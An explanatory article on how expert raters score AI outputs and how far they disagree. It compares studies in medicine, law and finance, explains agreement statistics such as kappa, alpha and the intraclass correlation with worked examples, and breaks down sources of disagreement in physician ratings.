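# Interpreting high disagreement among expert raters of AI outputs

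## Expert ratings of AI outputs and how often experts disagree

In an expert rating study, people with professional training score AI-written text in their own field. For example, a pharmacist might score an answer about drug doses, or a lawyer might score a research memo. Developers and researchers run these studies because much professional work has no answer key, so someone with the right training has to judge, for instance, whether advice to a parent is safe. These expert raters often give the same output very different scores. Most of the evidence on how far they differ comes from medicine, with less from law and finance.

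### How a rating study works

A study begins with prompts, the questions or tasks that go to the AI system. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, wanted to know how well chatbots advise parents about vitamin D deficiency in children. They gathered 92 candidate questions from search trends, parents' forums, clinical guidelines and discussion among experts, and kept 44. Then the AI answers. Each question went once to each of five chatbots, in a fresh chat every time, which produced 220 answers. (Asking only once leaves open whether a chatbot would give the same answer again.)

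The raters also need a rubric, a written list of criteria and score levels. The vitamin D study's rubric had two levels for safety, safe and unsafe, and five levels each for accuracy and empathy. Unsafe answers included those that gave harmful advice, left out urgent care when the symptoms called for it, or encouraged high doses without supervision. An item is one AI response to one prompt, judged on one criterion, so the 220 answers gave 220 items on safety and another 220 on accuracy.

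Some benchmarks have a separate rubric for each task. For *LifeSciBench*, a set of life-science research tasks, a specialist wrote each task and its rubric, and other experts reviewed them. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys wrote questions about United States law and broke each correct answer into about nine yes-or-no criteria.

Researchers then recruit and brief the raters. The vitamin D raters were five healthcare professionals with expertise in nutrition, paediatrics and child health communication. Before scoring, they studied the rubric and a table of what clinical guidelines recommend for each question. Other projects screen raters more strictly. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI systems on real work from 44 occupations, required its experts to have at least four years in the occupation and to pass a video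 interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

Each rater then scores alone, because raters who talk first may settle on a shared view, which would obscure how far they originally differed. Shi and colleagues also removed the chatbots' names and shuffled the answers, but they left length and formatting unchanged, so a rater might still have recognised a chatbot by its style. Last, an aggregation rule combines each item's ratings into one. Shi and colleagues used the majority rating for safety, which classed 20 of the 220 answers as unsafe.

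In some studies, experts compare outputs instead of scoring them. The GDPval graders saw a request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked the pieces. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

### An invented example

Suppose a user takes lisinopril and a water pill for high blood pressure and asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for back pain. The chatbot gives the usual dose but does not mention that the three drugs together can cause sudden kidney injury, especially in older or dehydrated people. The water pill lowers the volume of fluid in the body, while lisinopril and ibuprofen each weaken one of the ways the kidneys maintain their filtering pressure. The dose information is accurate, but leaving out the warning could harm the user, which makes this an error of omission.

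Five experts score the answer for safety on a 5-point scale, where 5 means no foreseeable harm:

| Rater | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Family doctor | 4 |
| Emergency doctor | 4 |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 5 |
| Kidney specialist | 1 |
| Pharmacist | 2 |

Three of the raters thought the answer fine or nearly so, and two thought it dangerous. The mean is 3.2, though nobody gave a 3, and the spread (the highest score minus the lowest) is four points, the most this scale allows. Someone who sees only the mean will assume the raters found the answer mediocre.

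Several things could have produced these scores, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. The prompt gives neither the user's age nor the state of their kidneys, so each rater had to assume them, and those assumptions can affect the score. The surgeon may have missed the danger of the drug combination and would have given a lower score had someone pointed it out. The raters may have read the rubric differently, with one counting only harm from what the answer states and another also counting harm from what it leaves out. Two raters who read the rubric alike may still hold different professional standards, for instance on whether a short answer about a dose must cover interactions with other drugs. The surgeon may also be more lenient than the kidney specialist and give nearly everything a higher score. Some of the disagreement may arise because individual raters are inconsistent,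 so the family doctor who gave the answer a 4 today might give it a 3 next week.

### What the scores are used for

Many ratings feed into benchmark scores, which people use to compare AI systems. An average can hide disagreement among raters, as with the 3.2, but disagreement can also decide the result. Legal Research Bench counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, so a single criterion on which attorneys would disagree can turn a pass into a fail.

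Expert scores also inform decisions about whether a model is safe to release. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The gap between the groups' grades is the evidence of how much the model helps. If two graders can differ on one plan by as much as the groups differ on average, a handful of plans is too few to establish how much it helps.

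Developers also use ratings to shape their models. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and their feedback informs how ChatGPT answers health questions. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes rubric scores and preferences between pairs of answers as the two main training signals when answers can't be verified automatically. A developer who trained on the mean of 3.2 would be treating the missing kidney warning as a moderate fault, although no rater judged it that way.

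Because experts are slow and expensive, developers often use an AI model to score outputs, then check its scores against a sample of expert ratings. They judge the model's agreement with experts against how often the experts agree with one another. On GDPval, the automated grader agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time, not far below the 70.8% rate at which the humans agreed with each other.

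The reference standard can depend on which experts were hired. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians labelled the same 50 items and agreed only moderately. All four AI graders were more permissive than the stricter clinician. They might have looked better if the other clinician had been the only reference.

### How far experts agree in recent studies

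Researchers usually summarise agreement with a reliability coefficient, which measures how closely raters' scores match across all the items and usually has a maximum of 1. The five vitamin D raters had a coefficient (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.84 on safety, which is very high. Agreement was easier for them because they had two levels to choose from, a guideline table to check answers against, and closely related fields.

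Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, asked five AI systems ten questions about bone stress injuries, the overuse damage common in runners and dancers. The questions came from an international consensus of specialists. Five experts in orthopaedic surgery, sports medicine, physiotherapy and radiology, each with at least 15 years' experience, rated all 50 answers on seven dimensions, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Their overall agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, was 0.73, but it was 0.84 on accuracy and only 0.29 on harm, the lowest of the seven.

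Gandini and colleagues attribute the low figure to the fact that judging potential harm depends more on context and the rater's clinical judgement than judging correctness does, and that specialties may weigh the same passage differently. This is plausible, but they did not compare the specialties. The scale may also have contributed. The dimension was called "harm" and 5 meant excellent, so a rater could easily have taken a high score to mean a lot of harm. One or two raters making that mistake would have lowered the coefficient.

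Disagreement on this scale also occurs in large studies. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements that 186 physicians made about health conversations with AI, usually with two physicians to a case. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. The three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) agreed even less, with agreement coefficients of 0.09 to 0.30.

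Agreement among experts varies as much outside medicine as within it, and seems to depend partly on how narrow the question is. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), Korean lawyers only judged whether an AI's reasoning covered a given legal issue and reached the right conclusion on it, and they agreed well. Attorneys in Legal Research Bench and financial analysts in *FinResearchBench II* (2026) checked answers against single lines of a rubric and agreed less. The lawyers in JudgmentBench, who scored whole pieces of legal work such as memos and contract revisions, agreed even less. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) fits this pattern less well. Its legal experts judged a broad question, whether technical documentation complied with the European Union's AI Act, but agreed about as much as the Legal Research Bench attorneys did on yes-or-no criteria.

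| Study | What the raters decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* | Does the reasoning cover this issue and get it right? | Krippendorff's alpha 0.87 |
| *AIReg-Bench* | Does this documentation comply with the AI Act? | Krippendorff's alpha 0.65 |
| Drozdov and colleagues | Does the legal answer meet this criterion? | 83.4%; kappa 0.64 |
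| *FinResearchBench II* | Does the financial report meet this criterion? | 81.1%; mean kappa 0.62 |
| Yang and colleagues | How many rubric points does this legal work earn? | coefficient 0.44 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Whose work is better, the AI's or the professional's? | 70.8% |

These rows are only loosely comparable. Unlike percentages, kappa and alpha correct for agreement by chance. The GDPval percentage also counts it as half an agreement when one grader sees a tie and the other a winner. Drozdov and colleagues describe the 83.4% in one place as agreement between pairs of attorneys and in another as agreement with the attorneys' majority. Agreement with the majority is an easier test because each attorney's own rating counts toward the majority.

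Raters can disagree even when their scores correlate almost perfectly. *FrontierFinance* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.986 between the scores of different finance graders. But correlation measures only whether scores rise and fall together. As Nagl (2026) points out in *SoK*, a survey of how people and machines grade legal writing, it can be perfect even if every grade is three points too high. When the finance graders did disagree, it was mostly over whether someone else could verify and maintain the financial model, and seldom over whether the numbers were right. Similarly, the bone stress panel agreed closely on accuracy but little on harm.

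Disagreement among expert graders predates AI. Nagl cites a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 student scripts. The graders had a model solution but no scheme for awarding points, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. Yet of the 19 evaluations of automated legal graders that Nagl tabulates, seven do not report how reliable the human grades were.

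## Measuring disagreement and reading the figures

Some measures of disagreement give the distance between scores, in percentages or points of the scale. Reliability coefficients compare the disagreement with another quantity, such as the agreement expected by chance or the differences between items. For the same ratings, one kind of measure can show high disagreement while the other shows low disagreement, so readers need to know what each is calculated from.

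### Percentages and scale points

Percent agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters gave the same score. With more than two raters, the usual method is to count pairs. Five raters form ten pairs on each item. In the ibuprofen example, only the family doctor and the emergency doctor gave the same score, so one pair in ten matches and 90% of pairs differ.

These percentages show how often raters differ but not by how much, since ratings of 4 and 5 count as the same disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. They also aren't corrected for chance agreement. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, imagines two people who diagnose depression at random. If each labels half the patients depressed, they will agree on 50% of patients. If each labels only 10% depressed, they will agree on 82%, because both will usually say no.

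Mean absolute deviation measures the size of the disagreement on an item:

mean absolute deviation = sum of the distances between each score and the mean score ÷ number of raters

The five ibuprofen scores are 0.8, 0.8, 1.8, 2.2 and 1.2 points from their mean, so their mean absolute deviation is 1.36 points. That is much smaller than their four-point spread, which depends only on the highest and lowest scores. With two raters, the mean absolute deviation is always half the gap between their scores.

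The three psychiatrists with the very low coefficients in the previous section look closer together when disagreement is measured by mean absolute deviation. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had them score 360 AI answers on eight 5-point criteria. The mean absolute deviation was 0.60 points where the danger was encouraging suicidal thoughts and 0.46 where it was responding punitively to ADHD. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 have a deviation of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 have one of 0.67, so the psychiatrists' highest and lowest scores were typically a point or two apart, though they differed by more on some criteria.

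### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who sort items into categories. It corrects their agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved. In Hallgren's worked example, two raters agree on 79 of 100 patients. One labels 50 of them depressed and the other 45. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would have agreed on depression 0.50 × 0.45 of the time and on its absence 0.50 × 0.55 of the time, for a total of 0.50. Kappa is (0.79 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.58.

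On an ordered scale it makes sense to penalise large gaps more than small ones. Weighted kappa does this:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

With the common quadratic weights, each disagreement counts as the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to three or more raters. The formula is the same, but observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all ratings. This pools the ratings from all raters, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each rater's category shares separately.

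Cohen's kappa can be higher when one rater is stricter than the other, even if they agree equally often. Suppose one lawyer passes 80 of 100 answers and another passes only 40, all of them among the first lawyer's 80. They agree on 60 answers, and Cohen's kappa is 0.29. If each had passed 60 answers and they still agreed on 60, it would be 0.17. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object to Cohen's kappa for this reason. Fleiss's kappa, which pools the raters' pass rates to calculate chance agreement, is 0.17 in both cases. But Hallgren points out that Fleiss designed it for studies in which different raters score each item, and recommends averaging Cohen's kappa over all pairs when the same raters score everything. For safety ratings, Hayes and Krippendorff's objection seems more important, because a difference in leniency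 can decide whether an answer passes.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For numerical scores, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same item. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole data set, whichever items they belong to. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means two scores for the same item are no closer than two picked at random.

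Alpha is convenient for expert panels because it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with categories, ranks or numbers (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). But whether scores are treated as categories, ranks or numbers can change the result a lot. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five people used 40 newspaper articles to rate how competitive a political challenger was, on a scale from 0 to 3. Alpha was 0.76 with the scores treated as ranks and 0.48 with the same scores treated as unordered categories, because most disagreements were only one point apart on the scale.

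### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items. It has two main definitions:

absolute agreement = item variance ÷ (item variance + leniency variance + residual variance)

consistency = item variance ÷ (item variance + residual variance)

Leniency variance comes from differences between the raters' average scores. Residual variance is what remains, including case-specific differences and within-rater inconsistency. The next section separates these two.

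Consistency, like correlation, is unaffected by differences in raters' leniency, so whether it is an acceptable measure depends on the use. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* gives the example of attractiveness ratings, where consistency is enough for picking out the highest-rated faces, but applying a fixed cut-off score requires absolute agreement. Likewise, consistency may be enough for ranking five chatbots, but not for deciding whether an answer is safe enough to release. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both consistency and absolute agreement. If consistency is clearly higher, the raters differ in leniency.

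Each definition also comes in a version for one rater and a version for the average of several. Averaging cancels some of the differences between raters, so the second figure is higher. If the figure for one rater is r, the figure for the average of k raters is:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Across all criteria, Jafari and colleagues report 0.27 for one psychiatrist's score and 0.53 for the average of three, both calculated from the same ratings. The higher figure applies only to the panel's average, not to any single psychiatrist's score.

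Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list ten forms of the ICC and ask researchers to state which they used. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* (2026), a study of answers to dental patients, is a good example because it specifies absolute agreement and defines one figure for a single evaluator and another for the mean of all three.

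### Low coefficients when scores barely vary

Every one of these coefficients depends on how much the items differ, as well as on how much the raters do. In this invented example, two raters score two sets of ten answers on a 5-point scale:

| Answers | Rater | Scores for answers 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed quality | A | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Mixed quality | B | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 4 |
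| Nearly all excellent | A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 |
| Nearly all excellent | B | 5, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |

In both sets the raters match on eight answers and are one point apart on the other two, so the observed disagreement is 0.2 in both. But two scores picked at random from the mixed set have an average squared difference of 3.58, so alpha is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 3.58, or 0.94. In the excellent set the average squared difference is only 0.19, and alpha falls to −0.06.

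Kappa can also change with the mix of answers, even when raters agree equally often. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Nearly all the shared answers were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that about half the shared answers were "no", the examiners still agreed on 53 eyes, but kappa rose to 0.77.

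In chatbot studies, kappa can be low despite high agreement when most of the answers are good. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two vascular surgeons score 110 chatbot answers for agreement with clinical guidelines, from 0 (misleading) to 2 (sound). The surgeons gave the same score to 108 answers (98.2%), yet weighted kappa was only 0.49, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 1.00.

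The published figures are consistent with both surgeons giving 107 answers the top score, both marking down one answer, and each marking down one more that the other gave the top score. Kappa would then depend on the one answer they both marked down. If they had both given it the top score instead, agreement would still have been 98.2%, but kappa would have been −0.01.

The interval is wide for the same reason. Zhong and colleagues calculated it with a bootstrap, drawing 2,000 random samples from their pairs of ratings, with repeats allowed, and recalculating kappa for each. If the pattern above is right, about a third of the usable samples leave out the one shared low score, which puts kappa at or just below zero. Nearly a tenth include that score but leave out both disputed answers, which makes kappa exactly 1.

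So the 0.49 is not evidence that the surgeons disagreed much. They also saw hardly any poor answers, so the 98.2% isn't evidence that they could recognise one. Artstein gives an extreme example from text labelling, in which about 200 of 19,000 words belong to a rare type. If two annotators each marked 200 words, with no words in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text, though they never agreed on where the rare type occurred. Unsafe answers are often rare too, so a study of whether experts agree on them has to include enough of them. Zhong and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about safety from such lopsided scores.

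Switching to another kappa won't solve this problem. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025), it affects all kappa-like measures, and researchers should check the coefficient for each category separately. Gwet's AC2, which Gandini and colleagues used for the answers on bone stress injuries, corrects for chance differently and usually gives higher values when scores bunch together. Comparing an AC2 from one study directly with a kappa from another is therefore a poor idea.

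### High coefficients from large panels

The opposite problem arises when a study reports the reliability of an average. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert asked 31 Flemish clinicians to check AI summaries of 30 hospital discharge letters. For each summary, the clinicians answered 94 yes-or-no questions about its layout and content. The median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36, but the ICC for their averaged answers was 0.945.

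Deschepper and colleagues attribute the discrepancy partly to the high share of "yes" answers, particularly on layout, which they argue lowers kappa while inflating the ICC. The size of the panel is a better explanation. If one clinician's reliability is 0.36, the averaging formula gives 31 × 0.36 ÷ (1 + 30 × 0.36), or 0.946, for the mean of 31 clinicians' ratings. Their methods section does not state which form of ICC they used, but the match between this figure and their reported ICC strongly suggests the average form.

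Lopsidedness is also an unlikely explanation because, for yes-or-no questions, kappa and the single-rater ICC are nearly equal, so whatever lowers one should lower the other. The content questions alone show the same pattern. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.22, from which the averaging formula predicts an ICC of 0.90, and the reported ICC was 0.91.

The 0.945 therefore seems to apply to the mean rating of 31 clinicians, and few hospitals would have that many people check a summary. The clinicians also rated each summary's overall quality from 1 to 4, with an ICC of 0.78. If this ICC also applies to the mean of 31 ratings, the ICC for one clinician is about 0.10. One clinician's rating would then be a poor guide to another's, although Deschepper and colleagues conclude that the evaluators shared similar global impressions.

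### Negative values

Krippendorff says alpha can fall below zero because of sampling error or systematic disagreement. With systematic disagreement, scores for the same item are further apart than scores picked at random. This can happen when raters rank the items in opposite orders, or when they rank them identically but one is much stricter.

Suppose rater A gives ten answers two 3s, six 4s and two 5s, and rater B scores every answer exactly two points lower. Their scores correlate perfectly and the consistency ICC is 1. Alpha compares the squared difference between the two scores for each answer, which is always 4, with the average squared difference across all pairs of scores. That average is only 2.95, because nearly half of the pairs come from the same rater and don't contain the two-point gap. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4 ÷ 2.95, or −0.36. The absolute-agreement ICC is low but still positive,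 at 0.18, because it treats leniency as a separate source of variance.

Jafari and colleagues' lowest result looks like a case of this. On whether an answer made the AI's limits clear, alpha was −0.20 and the single-rater ICC was 0.09. The scores point to a difference in leniency, though the paper's explanation of the negative alpha, that when one psychiatrist scored high the others systematically scored low, sounds like opposite rankings. The most lenient psychiatrist averaged 3.82 on this criterion and the strictest averaged 2.13. The strictest gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, so that psychiatrist's scores barely rank the answers.

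### What two or three raters can show about one item

Coefficients describe a whole set of items, so the only evidence about a single item is the few scores it received. When two raters disagree, you can't tell from their scores which of them is unusual. A third rater breaks the tie on a yes-or-no question, but not very reliably. If 80% of the profession would call an answer safe, a random panel of three will have a majority for "unsafe" about one time in ten. If the profession is evenly divided, the panel will still be unanimous a quarter of the time.

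Some disagreement will look meaningful when it is only chance. Borgohain and Mariathas's pairs of physicians split on 22.5% of cases, but that rate would also arise if every case were equally clear and each physician had an independent 13% chance of departing from the usual answer. So the split rate alone can't establish that the split cases were harder than the rest.

Wide splits can arise in the same way. Suppose each rater has a 50% chance of scoring an answer 3, a 20% chance each of scoring it 2 or 4, and a 5% chance each of scoring it 1 or 5. Two raters will be at least three points apart on 4.5% of such answers. In a study with 200 of them, about nine will have wide splits, even though those nine are no different from the rest.

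With three raters the figure rises to 11%, and with five it reaches 27%, because each extra rater adds another chance of an extreme score. The spread is therefore unsuitable for comparing panels of different sizes. The average gap between pairs of raters doesn't have this problem.

### The usual cut-offs

Researchers often translate a coefficient into a word such as "moderate" or "good". Hallgren sets out the three most common schemes, by Landis and Koch, Krippendorff, and Cicchetti, and Koo and Li propose a fourth:

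| Scheme | Intended for | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch (1977) | Kappa | 0 to 0.20 slight; 0.21 to 0.40 fair; 0.41 to 0.60 moderate; 0.61 to 0.80 substantial; above 0.80 almost perfect |
| Krippendorff (1980) | Content analysis | Below 0.67 discount the conclusions; 0.67 to 0.80 tentative conclusions; above 0.80 definite conclusions |
| Cicchetti (1994) | ICC | Below 0.40 poor; 0.40 to 0.59 fair; 0.60 to 0.74 good; 0.75 and above excellent |
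| Koo and Li | ICC | Below 0.50 poor; 0.50 to 0.75 moderate; 0.75 to 0.90 good; above 0.90 excellent |

None of these cutoffs was calculated from how much error a decision can tolerate. Landis and Koch called their divisions arbitrary. Krippendorff based his cutoffs on experience in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, and accepted that other studies would need different ones. Koo and Li write that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability, and suggest theirs as a rule of thumb for studies with at least three raters and 30 varied items.

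The schemes also contradict one another. The attorneys in Legal Research Bench had a kappa of 0.64, which is "substantial" under Landis and Koch's scheme but too low to rely on under Krippendorff's. An ICC of 0.45 is "fair" under Cicchetti's scheme and "poor" under Koo and Li's. A study can therefore make the same figure sound good or bad by choosing its scheme, so the label alone gives readers little information.

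Koo and Li's more useful advice is to judge the interval and not just the estimate. In a newspaper example, Hayes and Krippendorff report an alpha of 0.76 with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimate a probability of about 1% that the true value was below 0.70 and about 95% that it was below 0.80, so the data would comfortably meet a standard of 0.70 but almost certainly fail one of 0.80. The vascular surgeons' interval covers every band from no agreement to perfect agreement, which is too wide to support any single label.

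### Choosing what to report

A sound rule is to report disagreement in scale points alongside one reliability coefficient and its uncertainty interval. Two easily understood measures in scale points are the average gap between pairs of raters and the share of items whose ratings differ by two points or more. For yes-or-no criteria, the equivalent is the share of rater pairs that disagree. A count of how many items received each score lets the reader see whether a low coefficient comes from a narrow range of scores.

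Alpha is a reasonable default coefficient, particularly if some ratings are missing. If every rater scored every item on a numerical scale, the single-rater ICC for absolute agreement is a good alternative. The average form of the ICC is appropriate only when people will use the panel's mean, and then researchers should also report the single-rater figure. Researchers should choose the coefficient and its settings before they see the scores, since the same ratings can produce 0.27 or 0.53 depending on that choice.

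The dental study calculated its interval by resampling the answers while keeping each answer's three scores together. The interval therefore accounts for chance variation in which answers were included, but not in which evaluators scored them. Three other experts might agree more or less than the interval suggests.

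## Dividing disagreement among raters, rubric and cases

A reliability coefficient combines every kind of disagreement into one figure, but different kinds need different remedies. If one rater is stricter than the others on everything, a researcher can adjust that rater's scores. If raters contradict their own earlier scores, there is no consistent bias to correct, but averaging more ratings helps. To tell these apart, researchers divide the variation in scores by source.

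### The parts of a score

Generalizability theory, a method that researchers often apply to exam marks, treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + output effect + criterion effect + leniency difference + case-specific difference + within-rater inconsistency

The output effect is how far the raters as a group place an AI output above or below the average. The criterion effect arises because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Neither counts as disagreement, since raters can agree completely that one answer is better than another. The last three parts do count as disagreement, but classical test theory, the older approach, can't separate them because it has a single error term, as Tavakol and Brennan (2013) explain in *Medical education assessment*.

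Real data often need more terms, because a rater may be strict on only one criterion. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five researchers in AI for chemistry scored 30 outputs from a drug-discovery assistant. One researcher marked a single output "below target" on whether the assistant had done as much as its role required, while another marked 13. The five agreed much more closely on whether the outputs were complete.

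### A table worked by hand

Suppose three raters score four answers for safety on a 5-point scale:

| Rater | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Answer's average | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The overall average is 3. Rater A is one point more lenient than that and rater C one point stricter. Answers 1 and 2 are one point better than average, and answers 3 and 4 one point worse. Adding these effects to the average predicts every score for answers 1 and 2 exactly. For answers 3 and 4, it predicts scores of 3, 2 and 1 from raters A, B and C. But rater A gave answer 3 a 4 and answer 4 a 2, while rater B gave them a 1 and a 3, so each of those four scores is one point off the prediction.

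Answers 1 and 4 both have a spread of two points. Leniency explains the whole spread on answer 1, but it can't explain why rater A, who is usually lenient, scored below rater B on answer 4.

Each source's share of the variation is the sum of its squared effects over the 12 scores, divided by the total for all sources. The differences between answers contribute 12, leniency 8 and the leftovers 4. The total, 24, is also the sum of the squared distances between the scores and 3. So half the variation comes from the answers, a third from leniency and a sixth from the leftovers.

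With so few scores, these shares are slightly off because the leftovers also affect the averages. The standard correction, analysis of variance, gives variances of 1.11 for answers, 0.83 for leniency and 0.67 for the leftovers, or about 43%, 32% and 26% of the total. The intraclass correlation, calculated from these variances, is 0.43 for absolute agreement and 0.63 for consistency.

The leftover 0.67 still mixes case-specific differences with inconsistency. Rater A may have a settled reason for liking answer 3, or may have been in a generous mood. Suppose all three raters score the four answers again a month later, and four of the 12 scores change by one point. The variance due to inconsistency is half the average squared change, because both the old and new scores contain some inconsistency. That gives (4 ÷ 12) ÷ 2 = 0.17, which leaves 0.50 for case-specific differences.

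### The noise audit

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar division in their book *Noise* (2021). In a noise audit, an organisation gives the same realistic cases to several professionals, who judge them independently. The organisation can measure how far the judgements differ without knowing the right answers. The total, system noise, divides like this:

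system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) gives the book's definitions. Level noise is the difference between judges' average judgements and corresponds to leniency. Pattern noise is an interaction between judge and case. Its stable part recurs when the judge sees the case again and corresponds to case-specific differences, while occasion noise comes from passing influences such as fatigue and corresponds to within-rater inconsistency.

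Noise can make up most of a score. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating relates to actual performance.

The book's framework only partly suits AI ratings, because it treats noise as unwanted variation among raters who should be interchangeable. A surgeon and a kidney specialist on the same panel are not interchangeable. In the ibuprofen example, the kidney specialist's score of 1 would partly count as pattern noise, although it may well be the most accurate score on the panel. An audit can measure how large each kind of disagreement is without showing which rater is right.

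### Physicians' disagreement in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas applied this approach to HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with physician-written criteria. In this data, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases, where each case is one AI answer judged on one of 34 criteria. Most cases (94.1%) had exactly two raters. The physicians gave a pass in 77.0% of their judgements and disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases.

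Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance of the judgements into three parts:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Left over | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

General leniency therefore mattered little. A variance of 0.0043 means that a physician's pass rate typically lay about seven percentage points from the average.

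The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in whether an answer passed, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. Some of that 15.8% also seems to reflect disagreement, because the criterion's share halved when Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for physicians who were strict on particular criteria. If the other half went to the new term, this kind of strictness accounts for about 8% of the variance, roughly three times as much as general leniency.

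### What the 81.8% contains

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% as case-specific differences plus inconsistency, and conclude that physician disagreement is overwhelmingly specific to the case. But their model has no term for the case. If an answer doesn't tell someone with chest pain to go to hospital, and both physicians fail it on a criterion that most answers pass, the model puts most of the gap between their judgements and the criterion's average into the remainder, even though the physicians agree. The 81.8% must therefore include real differences in answer quality that physicians agree on.

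A rough calculation indicates how much. For yes-or-no ratings, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of raters disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas put that rate at about 0.22, so the variance within cases is about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, which makes disagreement of every kind about 61% of it. The other 39% comes from differences on which physicians agree. The criterion can account for at most 15.8 points of that, so at least 23 points must be sitting in the remainder:

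| Source | Published share | Rough share after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Quality differences that physicians agree on | part of the 81.8% | 23% |
| Case-specific differences and inconsistency | part of the 81.8% | 59% |

The split rate also indicates that physicians agree about quality more than the 81.8% remainder suggests. If that whole remainder were disagreement, two physicians would split on about 30% of cases, but they split on 22.5%. If each had passed 77% of cases at random, they would have split on 35% (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The actual rate is about a third below this random rate, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36, so disagreement is still the largest part of the variance.

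Studies that include a term for the thing rated don't have this problem. *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* analyses supervisors' ratings of trainee ear, nose and throat surgeons. Real differences between trainees accounted for 26.9% of the variance, supervisors' leniency for 10.8%, and the tendency of particular supervisors to favour particular trainees for 10.4%. The residual was 40.1%. Without a term for the trainee, the residual would also have included much of the 26.9%.

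### Predicting which cases will split

Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether features of a case predict disagreement among raters. Accounting for HealthBench's own labels for topic and type of criterion left the remaining variation almost unchanged. Raters disagreed somewhat more often on criteria with evaluative wording, but wording, criterion length and answer length together explained only about 1% of the variation. No two specialties differed reliably. Missing information in the prompt was one of the few features with a clear effect.

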